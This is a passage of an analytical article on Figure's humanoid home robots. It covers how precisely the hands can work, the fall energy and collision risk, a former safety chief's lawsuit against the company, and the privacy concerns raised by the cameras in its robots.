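However, toys, towels and comforters don't need precise handling, and Brooks's claim was about dexterity. The result shows that he underestimated how much recordings of people can help household robots in general, but he may still be right about buttons, needles and jammed zips. Robots with simple grippers have turned keys guided only by cameras, which counts against his argument, although they often failed. Figure could test the argument by having Helix try a few such tasks with its fingertip sensors on and off.

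Adcock agrees with Brooks about how much hands matter. He told O'Shea that the route to human-level intelligence in the physical world "is all going to start here with the hands". Figure is on its fifth generation of hands, and the hand it described in November has more actuators (motors that move joints) than an entire earlier robot. The hand also tracks its fingertips to within millimetres. That should help a robot copy the movements in a video, but the video still doesn't record touch.

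Brooks expects that in 15 years successful robots will have wheels and several arms, and that people will still call them humanoids. He also objects to legs because a falling robot can hurt someone. Figure 03 could release about 540 joules in a fall, which supports his concern. The energy depends on weight and height, so a robot half the size in every dimension would weigh an eighth as much and release a sixteenth of the energy. A knee-high humanoid that fell over would be only a nuisance.

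Soft coverings can't absorb that much energy. If 3 centimetres of foam took the whole 540 joules, the average force would be 18,000 newtons, about the weight of a large car. A real fall would spread the energy between the floor, the robot and the person, but the foam is clearly meant for smaller accidents, such as pinched fingers.

So the robot has to avoid falling in the first place. O'Shea pushed one as hard as she could and it stayed upright, and the work on lost joints is part of a project that Figure calls "Never Fall". These are sensible measures, but parents still lack a number, such as falls per thousand hours of walking, for comparing the risk with that of a tall bookcase or a large dog. Figure must have one, since it has a thousand robots and a system that tracks their faults.

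### The lawsuit by Figure's former safety chief

In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company. He alleges that Figure fired him after he warned executives, including Adcock, that the robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull". A Figure spokesperson said the company had dismissed him for "poor performance" and would discredit his allegations in court. As of 6 December 2026 none of the claims had gone to trial, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

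Gruendel was well placed to know about the risks. Zou, Parikh and Segal reported that in March 2025 he led robot safety at Figure and sat on committees that write American and international safety standards. They said he had outlined a strategy of backup sensors for joint forces, measures to make falls less harmful, and certified override systems. Figure announced a new safety team in *BotQ* that same month, and eight months later Gruendel was suing the company.

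The court will have to decide why Figure dismissed him. Figure doesn't need to wait for a trial to find out whether the robot can fracture a skull. It could have an outside laboratory measure the force when the robot's arm strikes a dummy head. The robot may well be strong enough, as many machines that can lift 20 kilograms are. Its safety in a home depends on how reliably it keeps its movements slow and gentle near people.

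Using the same robot in homes and businesses makes home safety harder. Figure 03's actuators can move twice as fast as before, so that it can pick and place items faster in commercial work. An arm moving twice as fast has four times the kinetic energy. Software can set a lower speed limit at home, but then a child's safety depends on that software working every time and on the robot detecting the child.

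### Cameras in private homes

A household robot carries cameras in its head and palms, and a microphone, into every room where it works. Figure also wants its robots to supply training data as they work. Adcock told O'Shea that the company was committed to anonymizing users' data and focused more on the robot's state, such as its joint positions, than on anything that could identify a person.

That focus is hard to reconcile with how Helix learns. A policy that works from camera images has to train on them, and joint positions alone wouldn't show it where the toy was. Figure presumably built the robot's wireless link for video too, since joint data wouldn't need that much capacity. Forty joints recorded 200 times a second, at four bytes per reading, produce about 115 megabytes an hour, which Figure 03 could send in a tenth of a second at 10 gigabits a second.

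Video of a home is hard to anonymize. Blurring faces does not hide family photographs, names on envelopes or labels on pill bottles. Diamandis also raises the danger that someone could hack a robot and stream private conversations from it. Anonymizing the training data would not prevent that.

Figure could promise to let customers switch off uploads completely. Helix runs on the robot's own computers, so the robot can work without sending images out of the house. Figure also gets far more footage from the people it pays through Index than a few thousand leased robots could supply. Without uploads, it would mainly lose recordings of its own robots' mistakes, which are valuable because Index contains only footage of people. 1X requires its first buyers to share data, and Figure hasn't said whether its own customers will have a choice.
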